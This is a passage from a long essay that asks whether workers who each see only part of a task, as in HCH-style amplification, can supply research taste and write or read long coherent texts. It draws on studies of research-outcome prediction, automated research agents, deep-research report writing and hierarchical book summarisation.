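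Poor taste is harder to notice than a badly divided design. If a brief leaves out a dependency, something usually breaks, and a test may find the problem. But a laboratory can run clean experiments on a dull question for years without any failure that would reveal the poor choice.

### What a brief would have to contain

Suppose a hospital laboratory wants a blood test that detects sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, hours before doctors notice it. Developing the test involves four kinds of decisions that depend on taste. A worker who sees only a small part of the project could make any of them if the brief supplied whatever the worker's training lacked.

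| Decision | What a well-trained worker knows already | What the brief has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Which kinds of question in the field have led somewhere | What rival groups are doing, what doctors would do with an answer, what the laboratory is equipped for, and some candidate questions |
| Choosing the approach | The usual methods and their weaknesses | The approaches the laboratory has tried and why each one failed |
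| Predicting which experiment will be informative | How such experiments usually turn out | All earlier results, including unpublished ones, and anything odd about the samples |
| Knowing when to stop | How long such projects usually take | Every attempt so far, the time and money left, the best other use for them, and what would count as success |

The right-hand column might fill only a page or two, but somebody has to know what belongs there. A list of candidate questions also leaves out any question that nobody has thought of. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) defines taste as two abilities, judging ideas and proposing them. A worker who picks from a list needs only the ability to judge ideas.

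One missing sentence can reverse a sound judgement. Suppose the laboratory can afford one more experiment. It can measure protein A again, which two earlier rounds found raised in patients who later developed sepsis, or it can measure protein B, on which the staff are evenly divided. If a researcher expects a result with probability p, the experiment yields on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits of information.

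The samples for both earlier rounds thawed in a broken freezer, and thawing can raise the level of A. A worker who doesn't know this is 95% sure about A, and expects only 0.29 bits of information from repeating it, compared with a full bit from testing B. Knowing about the freezer would lower the worker's confidence to nearer 50%. Repeating A would then be about as informative as testing B, and more urgent if the laboratory has already planned work around A.

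A short brief may even help a worker decide whether to stop a line of research, because a newcomer who reads a list of nine failures has no years of their own work to defend.

### Ramanujan's missing steps

Some people's taste seems to have no steps that a brief could describe. Alex Zhu's 2019 post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses the most famous example as an objection to HCH. A friend once read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that gave the answer for every street with such a house. He explained that as soon as he heard the problem, he knew the answer was a continued fraction. He then asked himself which one, and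 "the answer came to my mind".

Zhu accepts that HCH could use explicit verbal steps to check Ramanujan's results, most of which later mathematicians have verified. But he sees no reason to think such steps would have produced the results, since no mathematician after Ramanujan has reasoned in his style. HCH might therefore fall short of an AI that proves theorems the way Ramanujan did. This matters for safety because HCH is supposed to know whatever the AI it supervises knows. Zhu thinks HCH would have to reproduce the AI's intuitions to do that, though he says he may have misunderstood.

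The street puzzle, at least, does break into steps. If the house is number x, the two sums are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2. Multiplying by 8 and writing m for 2n + 1 and y for 2x turns this into

m² − 2y² = 1.

This is Pell's equation, which is usually solved with the continued fraction for √2. Cutting the fraction off at successive points gives 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169 and 577/408. Every other one, starting with 3/2, solves the equation, and 577/408 gives a street of 288 houses with the special house at number 204. A commenter under Zhu's post thought that an experienced mathematician could reach Pell's equation within a minute and would then think of continued fractions at once. On this view, Ramanujan's flash of insight was fast recall by someone who had spent thousands of hours on the subject.

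The commenter also cited Bruce Berndt, who proved the theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks one by one and is convinced that nothing simply "came to" Ramanujan. When G. H. Hardy called his taxi's number, 1729, dull, Ramanujan answered that it is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two ways. Berndt says that Ramanujan had written this down years before. Ramanujan did much of his working on a slate, which he wiped clean, and copied only results into his notebooks, so the lack of steps on paper is weak evidence that there were none. It doesn't show that there were steps either, and a puzzle that someone else posed is a poor guide to how he found identities nobody had asked about.

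Zhu's claim about checking is true of the street puzzle, since anyone can confirm that the house numbers on each side of 204 add up to 20,706. For deeper results, checking meant finding a proof, which took specialists decades. A tree of workers that could find such proofs would already be doing research, but it would still lack a way to choose which statements are worth proving.

Simple steps can sometimes substitute for research taste. In 2021 a team at the Technion in Israel published the Ramanujan Machine, a set of programs that propose formulas for constants such as e and π. One of its methods lists simple expressions containing the constant, lists continued fractions separately, calculates every entry to a few digits, and looks for values that occur in both lists. Two lists of a million entries make 10¹² pairs, of which about a hundred might agree to ten digits by chance, but practically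 none would agree to fifty. Matches that still agree when recalculated to more digits are therefore probably true formulas, and mathematicians have since proved some of them. The individual comparisons require no taste, but the team needed it to decide which kinds of expression to list.

Zhu's argument is weakest where it assumes that workers in HCH can use only what they can put into words. Like the wine taster, they may answer from a hunch. The same commenter argued that if a model can imitate today's best mathematicians, it should be able to imitate Ramanujan. A model trained on an expert's answers can learn the habit that produced them even if the expert never explained it. But this requires many of the expert's answers, and for abilities beyond any human's there is no expert to copy. Another commenter under *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* thought that HCH would have to work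 out how the theorem-proving AI reasons before it could match that AI, and that the work required might grow much faster than the AI itself.

### Taste that workers bring with them

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, used the term tacit knowledge for skill that people can't put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". People can pick out a familiar face among a thousand without being able to say how. Cyclists keep their balance by steering along curves that obey a formula, but hardly any of them know the formula, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi thought scientists choose research problems in the same way, by sensing a hidden pattern before they can say what it is. If they could already say what it was, there would be nothing left to find.

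The sociologist Harry Collins found support for this in the early 1970s, when he followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one. Part of the trouble was that the length of certain wires mattered a great deal and some builders didn't know it. Once they knew, it could have been included in a brief in a single line. Some knowledge that seems tacit can therefore be written down once someone notices it.

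If taste comes from training, defenders of bounded work can accept nearly all of Polanyi's point, because a worker brings that taste to the job, as the tax lawyer brings twenty years of practice. Some of the evidence supports the view that taste comes from training. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tests whether a model can tell which of two research ideas will perform better. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas with known results and let it look up related papers. On ideas about language processing, it chose correctly 64.4% of the time, far more often than human experts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies similar training to 8-billion-parameter models, using results from public leaderboards.

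Training can also copy one person's preferences. In *TIGER* (2026), two doctoral researchers and three language models rated ideas that an AI had written for 400 research requests. *TIGER* then trained a separate model on each rater's scores and used it to steer a small idea-writing model towards that rater's taste. The house buyer's 180,000 copies were assumed to share the buyer's preferences, and this training is a practical way to get part of the same effect.

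Trained taste has a drawback for safety, because people who read the messages between workers will see verdicts without arguments. They can track how often such verdicts prove right, but they can infer little from that record about verdicts that nobody can check.

### How much of taste is local

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring how much a worker has to be told about a particular project. They collected records of 2,653 machine learning experiments from nine set-ups, which had used about 172,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. They gave Claude Opus 5 a description of a set-up and a proposed change, sometimes with records of earlier experiments, and had it predict how much the change would help. They then compared the predicted ranking with the real one by rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and 0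 if they are unrelated.

| What the model could draw on | Rank correlation without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Records from the same set-up (average of five) | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Records from other set-ups only (average of five) | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Records from one set-up, given to 13 different models | −0.36 to 0.62 | 0.64 to 0.90 |

When given records, the weakest of the 13 models did better than the strongest did without them. Raising the model's reasoning effort from lowest to highest increased the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest effort raised it to 0.89. Project knowledge therefore improved predictions about experiments more than a stronger model or more reasoning did. When the model had to pick three of sixteen experiments, records from the same set-up also reduced the gain it missed by 58% on average.

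This local knowledge was all written down as settings and scores, so a brief could include it. But the model read between 34 and 536 earlier experiments before each prediction. That is far more than a page, though it fits in a current context window.

Records can mislead a reader who doesn't understand them. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights. A simple statistical rule predicted an improvement of 0.018 on the test measure because most similar changes had helped in other set-ups. But this set-up already used Muon, and the change worsened the result by 0.036. Opus 5, which had no records, predicted that the change would worsen the result by 0.035, based on what the set-up contained and what Muon does.

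Without records, general taste can partly predict which ideas will work. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, 2026) had models propose 288 changes to solutions of eight small machine learning problems, then asked five models to predict the new scores. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, and the real results explained 49% of the variation in its predictions. The team estimates that picking its favourite idea would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best one. All five models underestimated the large effects, which matter most to someone looking for a breakthrough.

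Bansal and colleagues also tested whether a written description of an idea is enough for someone else to implement it. Two models each implemented the same 66 ideas from the descriptions alone, and in 58 cases their scores were nearly the same. In most of the other eight, either the idea was vague and left choices to the implementer, such as which extra data to use, or one implementation failed. Once somebody with taste has made those choices, a worker without the whole picture can usually carry out the idea.

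The models' predictions are less useful in the natural sciences, because the models' confidence doesn't show which predictions to trust. *SciPredict* (2026) contains 405 questions about the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Models' accuracy was about 20% whether or not they judged a result predictable. Human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on results they considered unpredictable to about 80% on those they considered predictable. Laboratories use this judgement of which results are predictable to decide which experiments they can skip.

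Each of these predictions came from a bounded worker, a model that read one prompt and gave an answer. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, put a judge of this kind inside a research agent. At each step the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and the judge compared them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. The judge could also see some earlier programs and their scores. The agent then ran only the winner in full. On 20 machine learning tasks, this raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711. The score rose to 0.729 when the judge could run small pilot experiments before choosing. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, so these small judgements captured about 42% of the possible gain without pilots and 70% with them.

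### Judging and proposing whole ideas

Predicting a score is easier than deciding whether a project is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to rate research proposals written by a model, and tested whether other models preferred the same proposals. On the final 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, and most other models did no better than chance. *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would have agreed 77% of the time.

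The 77% came only after the pairs had been carefully selected. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance. After they discussed the proposals with a partner, agreement reached 68% among judgements they held with strong confidence, and Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals with a large difference in score. When experienced people disagree this much, a full-context reasoner has no obvious standard to meet either. The discussions also settled some disagreements that came from misreading a proposal, and a bounded worker can fix such errors by asking someone else to read it too.

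Models also judged proposals less accurately when their brief included the question that had prompted both, because they gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered it. On 18 such pairs, removing the question raised accuracy by 17 percentage points.

The results for proposing ideas are less encouraging. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) let models read the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals. They compared these with papers people in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals' ideas matched those of the human papers only 18% as well as the human papers' ideas matched one another. For choice of literature, the figure was 26%. Neither an overview of the field nor reading other agents' proposals helped much.

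The agents often found the right problem but took a different approach from the human researchers. One 2026 paper addresses models made up of many specialist parts, which are slow to load when needed. Its solution was to retrain the component that picks the specialists so that it favors recently used ones. One AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict which specialists to load in advance, while another was to do the same retraining as the paper.

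Matching what people published is a doubtful measure of taste, since a good idea may be one that nobody else has had. Zhong and colleagues therefore had 11 reviewers score 192 documents without knowing who wrote them. The AI proposals averaged 50 out of 100 for likely success and the human papers 71, and proposals that no human paper resembled scored lowest. But the model that matched the most human ideas, Llama 4 Scout, also got the worst ratings from reviewers, so the two measures of taste rank the models differently. None of the six models was its company's strongest at the time. Each agent wrote its whole proposal alone, so splitting the work can't explain the gap.

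### Agents that run whole projects

Complete projects test all four decisions at once, unless somebody has made some of them in advance. In FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the questions are already chosen and each has an answer that a computer can check. Google's AI co-mathematician, in which a coordinating agent hands lines of work to other agents, scored 48% in May 2026. In September, OpenAI reported 98% for its model GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version of the set. Because the scores come from different models and different versions of the test, they are weak evidence about the effect of dividing the work among agents. However, they show that models can choose approaches to very hard problems when they know that a definite answer exists.

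Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents a goal with an automatic score. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel to train a small model out of a bad behavior, such as deception or agreeing with users' mistakes. In each round an agent chose a method and trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored the result. The agent's session then ended, and its next session started fresh with a file on what the agent had tried, a survey of the literature, and a forum where all five posted their results.

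The project also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety research, who could spend up to eight hours on an idea but could not test and improve it. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven habits that people had worked on. Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, partly because the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. In a second trial, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

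Among the large projects on research agents, this one comes closest to bounded work. The workers forgot each session and relied on notes, but still got good results. In one run without the forum, the score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the possible improvement, which suggests that the notes were useful, though a single run can't prove it. But the automatic score removed most of the need for taste, because agents could see at once whether a choice had worked, as Derex's players could from the speed of the wheel. People had chosen the question and built the tests, and the agents often settled on the same method. When they worked on the habit of agreeing with users, 98% of their attempts used one kind of training.

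OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says people still set the research priorities. The announcement relies on the company's own measurements and doesn't compare divided with undivided work.

The agents had to supply much more of the research taste themselves in a study by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* The team took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 each question, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and a computing budget, but no hint about which approach was promising. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would for the conference.

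The agents did all the engineering without help, including repairing faulty machines and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial data, dropped them too early and fallen back on weaker ones. One planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that what it was looking for didn't exist. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

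Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. Some of the researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ran into most of the same problems, although that model used up its budget in just over two days.

Kirgis's lead agent was responsible for the whole project and sent jobs to sub-agents, as in Anthropic's research system. But it worked from compressed notes, and a software fault reset its session 14 times in one project and five times in the other. Compression probably explains why the agents forgot rules about page limits and exploration time, but it doesn't obviously explain why they chose poor data. Kirgis and colleagues don't think the resets made much difference, since both papers failed in the same way. So the agents showed poor taste even with far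 more context than a bounded worker would have, and their failure isn't evidence against bounded workers in particular.

One sub-agent in the study did have a bounded worker's view, since it saw only the finished paper and a review form. It never recommended acceptance in any round of revision. It raised several objections that the human authors later made too, including that the data was hand-picked. The lead agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but never started over with a new approach. The reviewer may have been hard to please. It never saw a good paper, so we can't tell whether it would have accepted one. Still, the reviewer had no stake in the work and judged this paper correctly, while the lead agent carried on despite knowing the whole project.

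## Long texts written or read in pieces

Most research ends in a paper, a report or a book. Critics of bounded work expect a text written in separate pieces by many workers to read like unrelated essays, even if each page is good. They also expect readers who each see only one chapter of a book to miss what the book is about.

A good long text builds its argument in a consistent voice, without contradicting or repeating itself, and its early passages prepare the reader for later ones. *ReasFlow* (2026), a multi-agent system for research in applied mathematics, uses a model to grade papers on such qualities. The grader checks whether references to other sections lead to real content, whether the abstract matches the body, and whether the paper is more than "a collection of disconnected sub-papers".

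### What an outline can hand over

Suppose a town council wants a report on an old bridge, and four workers each write one section: (1) the bridge's condition, (2) who uses it, (3) options and costs, (4) a recommendation.

| Demand | What the plan can settle beforehand | What shows only once the sections exist |
|---|---|---|
| No contradictions | One name for the bridge, one year for all prices | Section 1 gives the bridge ten more years, and section 3 assumes thirty |
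| No repetition | Which section covers which subject | Sections 1 and 3 both explain the 2019 inspection, because both need it |
| An argument that builds | The order of the sections and the question each answers | Section 2 finds that only 12 lorries a day cross, so a weight limit might be enough, but section 3 has no such option |
| A consistent voice | Reading level, tense, a sample paragraph | One writer hedges where another is blunt about the same evidence |
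| Early passages that prepare later ones | Definitions that later sections will need | Section 4 depends on erosion around one pier, which section 1 left out as minor |

Writing in order solves some of this. If the author of section 3 can read section 2, the paragraph on the weight limit gets written. But the author of section 1 can't know that section 4 will need the erosion, so somebody has to go back and add it.

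People who write long documents report the same problems. A participant in the study behind *TreeWriter* (2026), a writing tool, found it hard to keep the quality consistent from beginning to end. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) lists faults in drug documents drafted with AI, including two names for the same compound, identical lists in consecutive paragraphs, and three to five times as many words as experts use. Some groups put one person in charge of the overall vision and flow, while contributors supply expert knowledge. *A Leader-Driven Open Collaboration Platform for Exploring New Domains* (2026) studies this arrangement but concludes that it would need a proper measure of coherence and more articles to show that coherence improves.

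### Summarising a book that no worker has read

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, including Paul Christiano, tried a simple form of iterated amplification on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). They used versions of GPT-3 that could take in only 2,048 tokens, a few pages of text. A fixed rule cut each book into chunks. The model summarised every chunk, then summarised those summaries about a dozen at a time, and repeated this until one summary was left. The researchers also showed the model earlier summaries from the same level for context.

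Because every task was small, people could judge the model's work without reading the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgement would otherwise have cost over 50 times as much. For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15% got a 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones. The model's book summaries also got lower ratings than its work on any single level of the tree, since errors from every level end up in the final summary.

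Many of the summaries read like lists of events. One worker saw only a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which a man asks the heroine for her hand, and reported a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. That mistake is easy to fix by showing the worker a few more pages.

A harder case is a novel in which resentment builds between two characters through small details. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, so each worker sensibly leaves out the ones they see, and the main theme is missing from the summaries. Workers could catch it if asked how the two characters treat each other in each chapter, but nobody reading the summaries has a reason to ask. Wu and colleagues thought that learning how to split the task, instead of following a fixed rule, might help with some of these problems but perhaps not this one.

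Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *BooookScore*, compared this merging method with a running summary, which a model updates as it reads the book in order. They expected the running summary to handle links between chapters better, because the model always has a summary of the story so far. They used 100 books, averaging 190,000 tokens, that were new enough that models could not have memorised existing summaries. They scored each summary by the percentage of its sentences that had no confusing gap, jump, repetition or similar fault.

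| Model and chunk size | Merged summaries | Running summary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2,048 tokens | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| Claude 2, 2,048 tokens | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2, 88,000 tokens | 90.3 | 90.9 |

The running summary did worse with small chunks, even though it kept the story so far in view. This is probably because each update is complicated, since the model has to decide what to add, what to drop and whether to reorganise. An average book makes 93 chunks of 2,048 tokens, so the model revises its summary 92 times. With chunks of 88,000 tokens it does so only twice, and the disadvantage disappears.

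Human readers preferred the merged summaries overall by 54% to 44%, but 83% preferred the running summary for its level of detail. These results don't show whether the summaries were faithful to the books. The readers who marked confusing passages saw only the summaries, as did the model that Chang and colleagues then used for the same task. Claude 2 with large chunks wrote very coherent summaries, but its summary of a multigenerational family novel left out the entire first generation.

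Later work still uses both methods. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) applies them to books that exceed a model's context window. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) passes relevant source passages up the tree with the summaries or in place of them. A worker higher up could then see the request for a hand next to passages about a ball. The resentment would still be lost unless workers lower down thought its small signs worth passing on.

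Some models can now read a million tokens at once, so splitting a novel is often optional. In Xu and colleagues' tests, splitting did not harm summaries, but it did harm results on their masked-character task, which is more like noticing the resentment.

### Parallel writers, writers in turn and a single writer

Deep-research agents search the web and write long reports with citations, and their developers have divided the writing in several ways. *Wyvern* (2026) writes all sections at once, gives each writer the summaries of every source, and joins the sections end to end. In *SearchArt* (2026), parallel writers work in isolation, then an agent reads all their drafts to improve the links between them and unify the style. *AgentDisCo* (2026) writes chapters in order with the earlier ones in view, but its writer isn't allowed to change the outline. With this method, the writer of the bridge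 report's third section could read about the 12 lorries but couldn't add a section on weight limits.

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, tried parallel writing and gave it up. Lance Martin, who built its open research agent, describes three versions of it in a personal essay (Martin, 2025). In the first, a model turned the user's request into a list of sections, and separate workers researched and wrote them in parallel. The reports were sometimes disjointed. In the second, the agents planned their research more freely, but each still wrote its own section, and the reports were still disjointed. In the third, the agents only gather material, and one model writes the report in a single pass. LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) gives the same account and attributes the disjointed reports to poor coordination among the writers.

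In another post, LangChain (2025) generalised this, advising that reading is easier to run in parallel than writing. Its main reason was the same as Yan's for avoiding parallel sub-agents, that their unwritten decisions can conflict.

This is a company's description of its own practice, and Martin's essay and the company's post describe the same project, so they count as one source. Neither gives scores for the versions that wrote in sections, so there is nothing to compare with the 43.5 that Martin reports for the version with one writer on DeepResearch Bench, a test with 100 research tasks. LangChain also found that a single agent did worse at the research itself when a question had several parts, because it searched less deeply on each.

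Two experiments from 2026 found that writing in sections worked better. *FS-Researcher* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses two agents that share a folder. One searches the web and fills the folder with notes and saved pages. The other writes an outline and then one section per session, looking things up in the folder and checking each section against a list, and reviews the whole report at the end.

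On DeepResearch Bench a judge model scores each report against a reference report, and the result is

100 × S / (S + R),

where S is the report's score and R the reference's, so 50 means that they are equally good. Writing in sections got 52.76 and writing everything in one pass from the same notes got 47.63. The sectioned reports therefore earned roughly 12% more points than the reference, and the single-pass ones about 9% fewer. The largest loss was in insight. Zhu and colleagues thought that reports written in one pass tend to read like lists of facts. The score fell to 42.41 when one agent did both the searching and the writing.

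The comparison has two weaknesses. The section writer put in much more work, with unlimited sessions and several rounds of checking. The two versions also may not have answered the same questions. Zhu and colleagues say they ran these tests on ten sampled questions, but the 52.76 and its four component scores are identical to the system's results on the full benchmark.

The LongCat Team at the Chinese company Meituan (2026) tested parallel writers more directly in *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*. In its system, three planners search briefly and propose outlines, which other agents merge and criticise. Each section writer receives the complete plan and one assignment, then does its own research. Editors revise the assembled draft.

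| Arrangement | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel section writers, then editors | 48.68 | 79.14 |
| The same without editors | 48.60 | 78.00 |
| One researcher writes the whole report from the same plan | 45.64 | 78.49 |
| Parallel section writers and editors with simpler planning | 44.65 | 74.46 |

The plan made the biggest difference. When the planners' work was poorer, the section writers did worse than a single writer with a good plan. Dividing the writing added about three points on one test and less than one on the other. The single researcher also had to search and write within one history, which put it at a disadvantage to LangChain's writer, which starts from finished notes.

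The difference in plans may also explain why LangChain got worse results with parallel writers. Martin's first planner returned a list of sections, whereas LongCat's plan specifies each section's scope, questions and required cases. In a report on managing investments, LongCat's critic flagged that the plan omitted a method called Deep Portfolio Theory and had it added before writing began. But models also improved between late 2024 and 2026, and nobody has separated the effect of better plans from that of better models.

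*Deep-Reporter* (2026) writes a report's sections in order. According to the LongCat team, each writer gets a running summary of the report so far and the most recent text word for word. This workflow raised the full report's average score for coherence and fluency from 8.6 to 30.9.

In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), industry practitioners saw little difference between single-agent and multi-agent reports on failed software tests. They rated the single agent's report higher in one case and the multi-agent report higher in the other. The single agent was about three times as fast and cost half as much. Two cases are very few, but practitioners rated these reports, whereas language models did all the scoring in the other two experiments.

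### What the judges can miss

Those scores mostly measure coverage. On DeepResearch Bench II, a report passes an item if it contains a particular fact or inference. A report that explains the 2019 inspection in three sections passes that item just as well as one that explains it once. The rubric Anthropic used for its research system had five criteria (accuracy, citations, completeness, source quality and tool use), none of which assessed whether the report was coherent.

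Judge models also have trouble detecting the faults that parallel writing is most likely to cause. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found that deep-research agents repeat material across sections with slight changes of wording, and that a model judging a complete report often misses the repetition. The paper therefore has the judge compare paragraphs two at a time and rate each pair from 0 to 4. Some of the measured gains from writing in sections may come from judges missing this repetition.

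LongCat's results on its developers' own test fit this suspicion. Its reports scored 87.11 for content, compared with 87.10 for ChatGPT's, and did better on analysis. But they scored 52.99 for organisation and clarity, compared with 74.64 for ChatGPT's. The division of labour may not be the cause, because these are whole products with different models. OpenAI publishes little about how its product writes, though *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (2026) classes it among systems that plan, search and write once, with no revision stage.

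A judge model is more dependable when its task is narrow. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 look for faults in one sentence at a time, with the whole summary in view. People agreed with 78% of the faults it reported, and with 80% of those that human readers had reported. When GPT-4 had to mark all the faults in a summary at once, it produced too many trivial questions. Chang and colleagues did not measure how many faults GPT-4 or the human readers missed.

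### Repairing the joins

Defenders of sectioned writing can answer that a reviser will remove the repetition and smooth the transitions afterwards. In LongCat, for example, one editor reads the assembled draft and decides which section should keep each piece of repeated material, and other editors each rewrite one section to match. In the report on investments, two sections described the same finding by the economists Fama and French, because it undermines one theory and motivates another. The editor kept the details in the second section and had the first mention the finding briefly and point to the second.

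The result still contained a reference to "S1.5", which readers can't follow because the final headings no longer carry those numbers. Overall, the editors added 0.08 points on one test and 1.14 on the other. With stronger instructions, three rounds of editing raised a readability score to 53.96, where 50 means no better than the unedited draft. A single round with those instructions slightly lowered the scores for content.

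Revision can also damage a text. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked five deep-research systems to revise their own reports. The systems made over 90% of the requested changes but lost or weakened 16% to 28% of the content the reports had already covered. All five lost content even when the requests concerned only formatting. Better prompts and a separate sub-agent for revising did not solve the problem.

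Some of the damage probably comes from rewriting the whole text. LangChain's system, one of the five, rewrites its report from scratch on every turn. Small pieces are an advantage here, because each of LongCat's section editors returns only its own section and can damage at most a twentieth of the report.

LongCat's editors all read the full draft, but much of their work doesn't require it. To find a contradiction or a repetition, a worker needs to see only the two sections involved. A report with 19 sections has 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs. Each section appears in 18 of them, so checking every pair means reading the equivalent of 18 full drafts. If LongCat's 19 section editors and the editor who directs them each read the whole draft, that is 20 drafts. *Nomad* (2026), a research agent, measures repetition by comparing pairs of sections, and checks only a sample of pairs when a report is long.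 Another worker can compare the voice of each page with a sample page.

The argument is harder to check in pieces. A worker could read a list with one line per section and see whether the order makes sense. If the line for the bridge report's second section is "12 lorries a day", the worker may ask why nobody considered a weight limit, but "describes the traffic" gives them no reason to ask. Whoever writes the lines faces the same difficulty as the workers who summarised the chapters of a novel. Other faults, such as taking too long to reach the point, may be noticeable only to someone who reads the report from start to finish.

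Letting one reviser see the whole draft gives up fairly little safety, because people can read the same draft and compare it with the revised one. But a reviser who sees a gap may not be able to fill it. LongCat's editors can use only facts already in the draft, and its plan stays fixed while the section writers work. A reviser who noticed the missing weight limit could write that the council should consider one, but couldn't find out what it would cost.

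## Ways to rebuild an understanding from pieces

LongCat's team chose not to let its editors look things up, but other systems let workers fetch what they need, leave notes for each other or answer follow-up questions. Defenders of bounded work have at least six such replies to premise 3, the claim that briefs and answers cannot pass an overall understanding from one worker to another or rebuild it from pieces.

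The bug in the online shop is a fair test for all six. The right repair is one line in the file that displays the price. Dividing by 100 in the ten lines that fetch the price would break the tax calculation, which expects cents. Suppose the program has 2,000 files, too many for any brief to include.

### Opening what the brief left out

The simplest help is a pointer, a reference that the worker may open. The brief for the bug could include a pointer to a list of every place that uses the ten lines. A search program can compile that list in a second without understanding anything. The worker opens the list, finds the display and the tax calculation, reads both, and makes the repair in the display. It has read perhaps 60 lines.

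With pointers, the planner only has to make sure that workers can find the facts, not predict which ones will matter. But workers who search the program will find only what it contains. Suppose the shop's accountant copies raw prices out of the database every quarter, under an arrangement made by email. A worker who decides to store all prices in euros will find no warning against it in the code.

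Putting more into every brief is a poor substitute. *Beyond Context Limits* (Luo, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that splits its own work into subtasks. In an earlier design, each subtask got only its own instruction, which might leave out something it needed. Adding the instructions from every level above was also risky, because even large models could get confused and work on the wrong one. In the newer design, a single model does everything in one run. It keeps the instructions and conclusions of the levels above in view, and the system deletes most of the detail of finished subtasks. While changing the display, such a model would still have "the tax calculation expects cents" in view, but probably not the tax file itself.

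### Notes, and workers who only tidy them

A pointer is useful only if it leads to something written down. If the first worker learns that the tax calculation expects cents but reports only "fixed", the next person to touch the price has to rediscover this. Shared notes prevent this until they grow too long, as Ought's relay players found. A reader of Ought's account suggested telling every nth player to only organise the notes. Otherwise, players start reading, hoping to write code, get frustrated, and begin to reorganise when most of their time is gone.

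Regularly condensing the notes might remove the limit on how much work a chain of players can do. With ten-minute turns, two minutes to read the problem and half a minute to read each earlier player's notes, a chain can do at most 68 minutes of work, however many people join. If every fifth player instead spends the turn cutting the notes down to one minute of reading, the next four can work for 7, 6.5, 6 and 5.5 minutes. The chain then gets 25 minutes of work out of every 50 for as long as people keep joining. This assumes that one minute of notes can always hold whatever later players will need, which may not be true.

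Developers of language-model agents face the same problem when they compress a long history, which they call compaction and Yan called hard to get right. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that compaction is now routine. Anthropic recommends compacting at roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work and at 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex tasks, long before the context window is full.

Whoever writes the notes doesn't know what later workers will ask. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) models a writer who must commit to the notes before the question arrives. Each new round starts from the last set of notes, so it can only lose more information. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, found that a shortened text's usefulness for the present question does not reliably predict its usefulness for later ones. In the shop, notes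 that are sufficient for the repair ("display corrected, all tests pass") may leave out the remark about cents that next month's worker needs to add a discount.

The quality of the notes matters. *CompactionRL* (2026) changed only the model that wrote the summaries, and the final results changed greatly.

### Short views on long jobs

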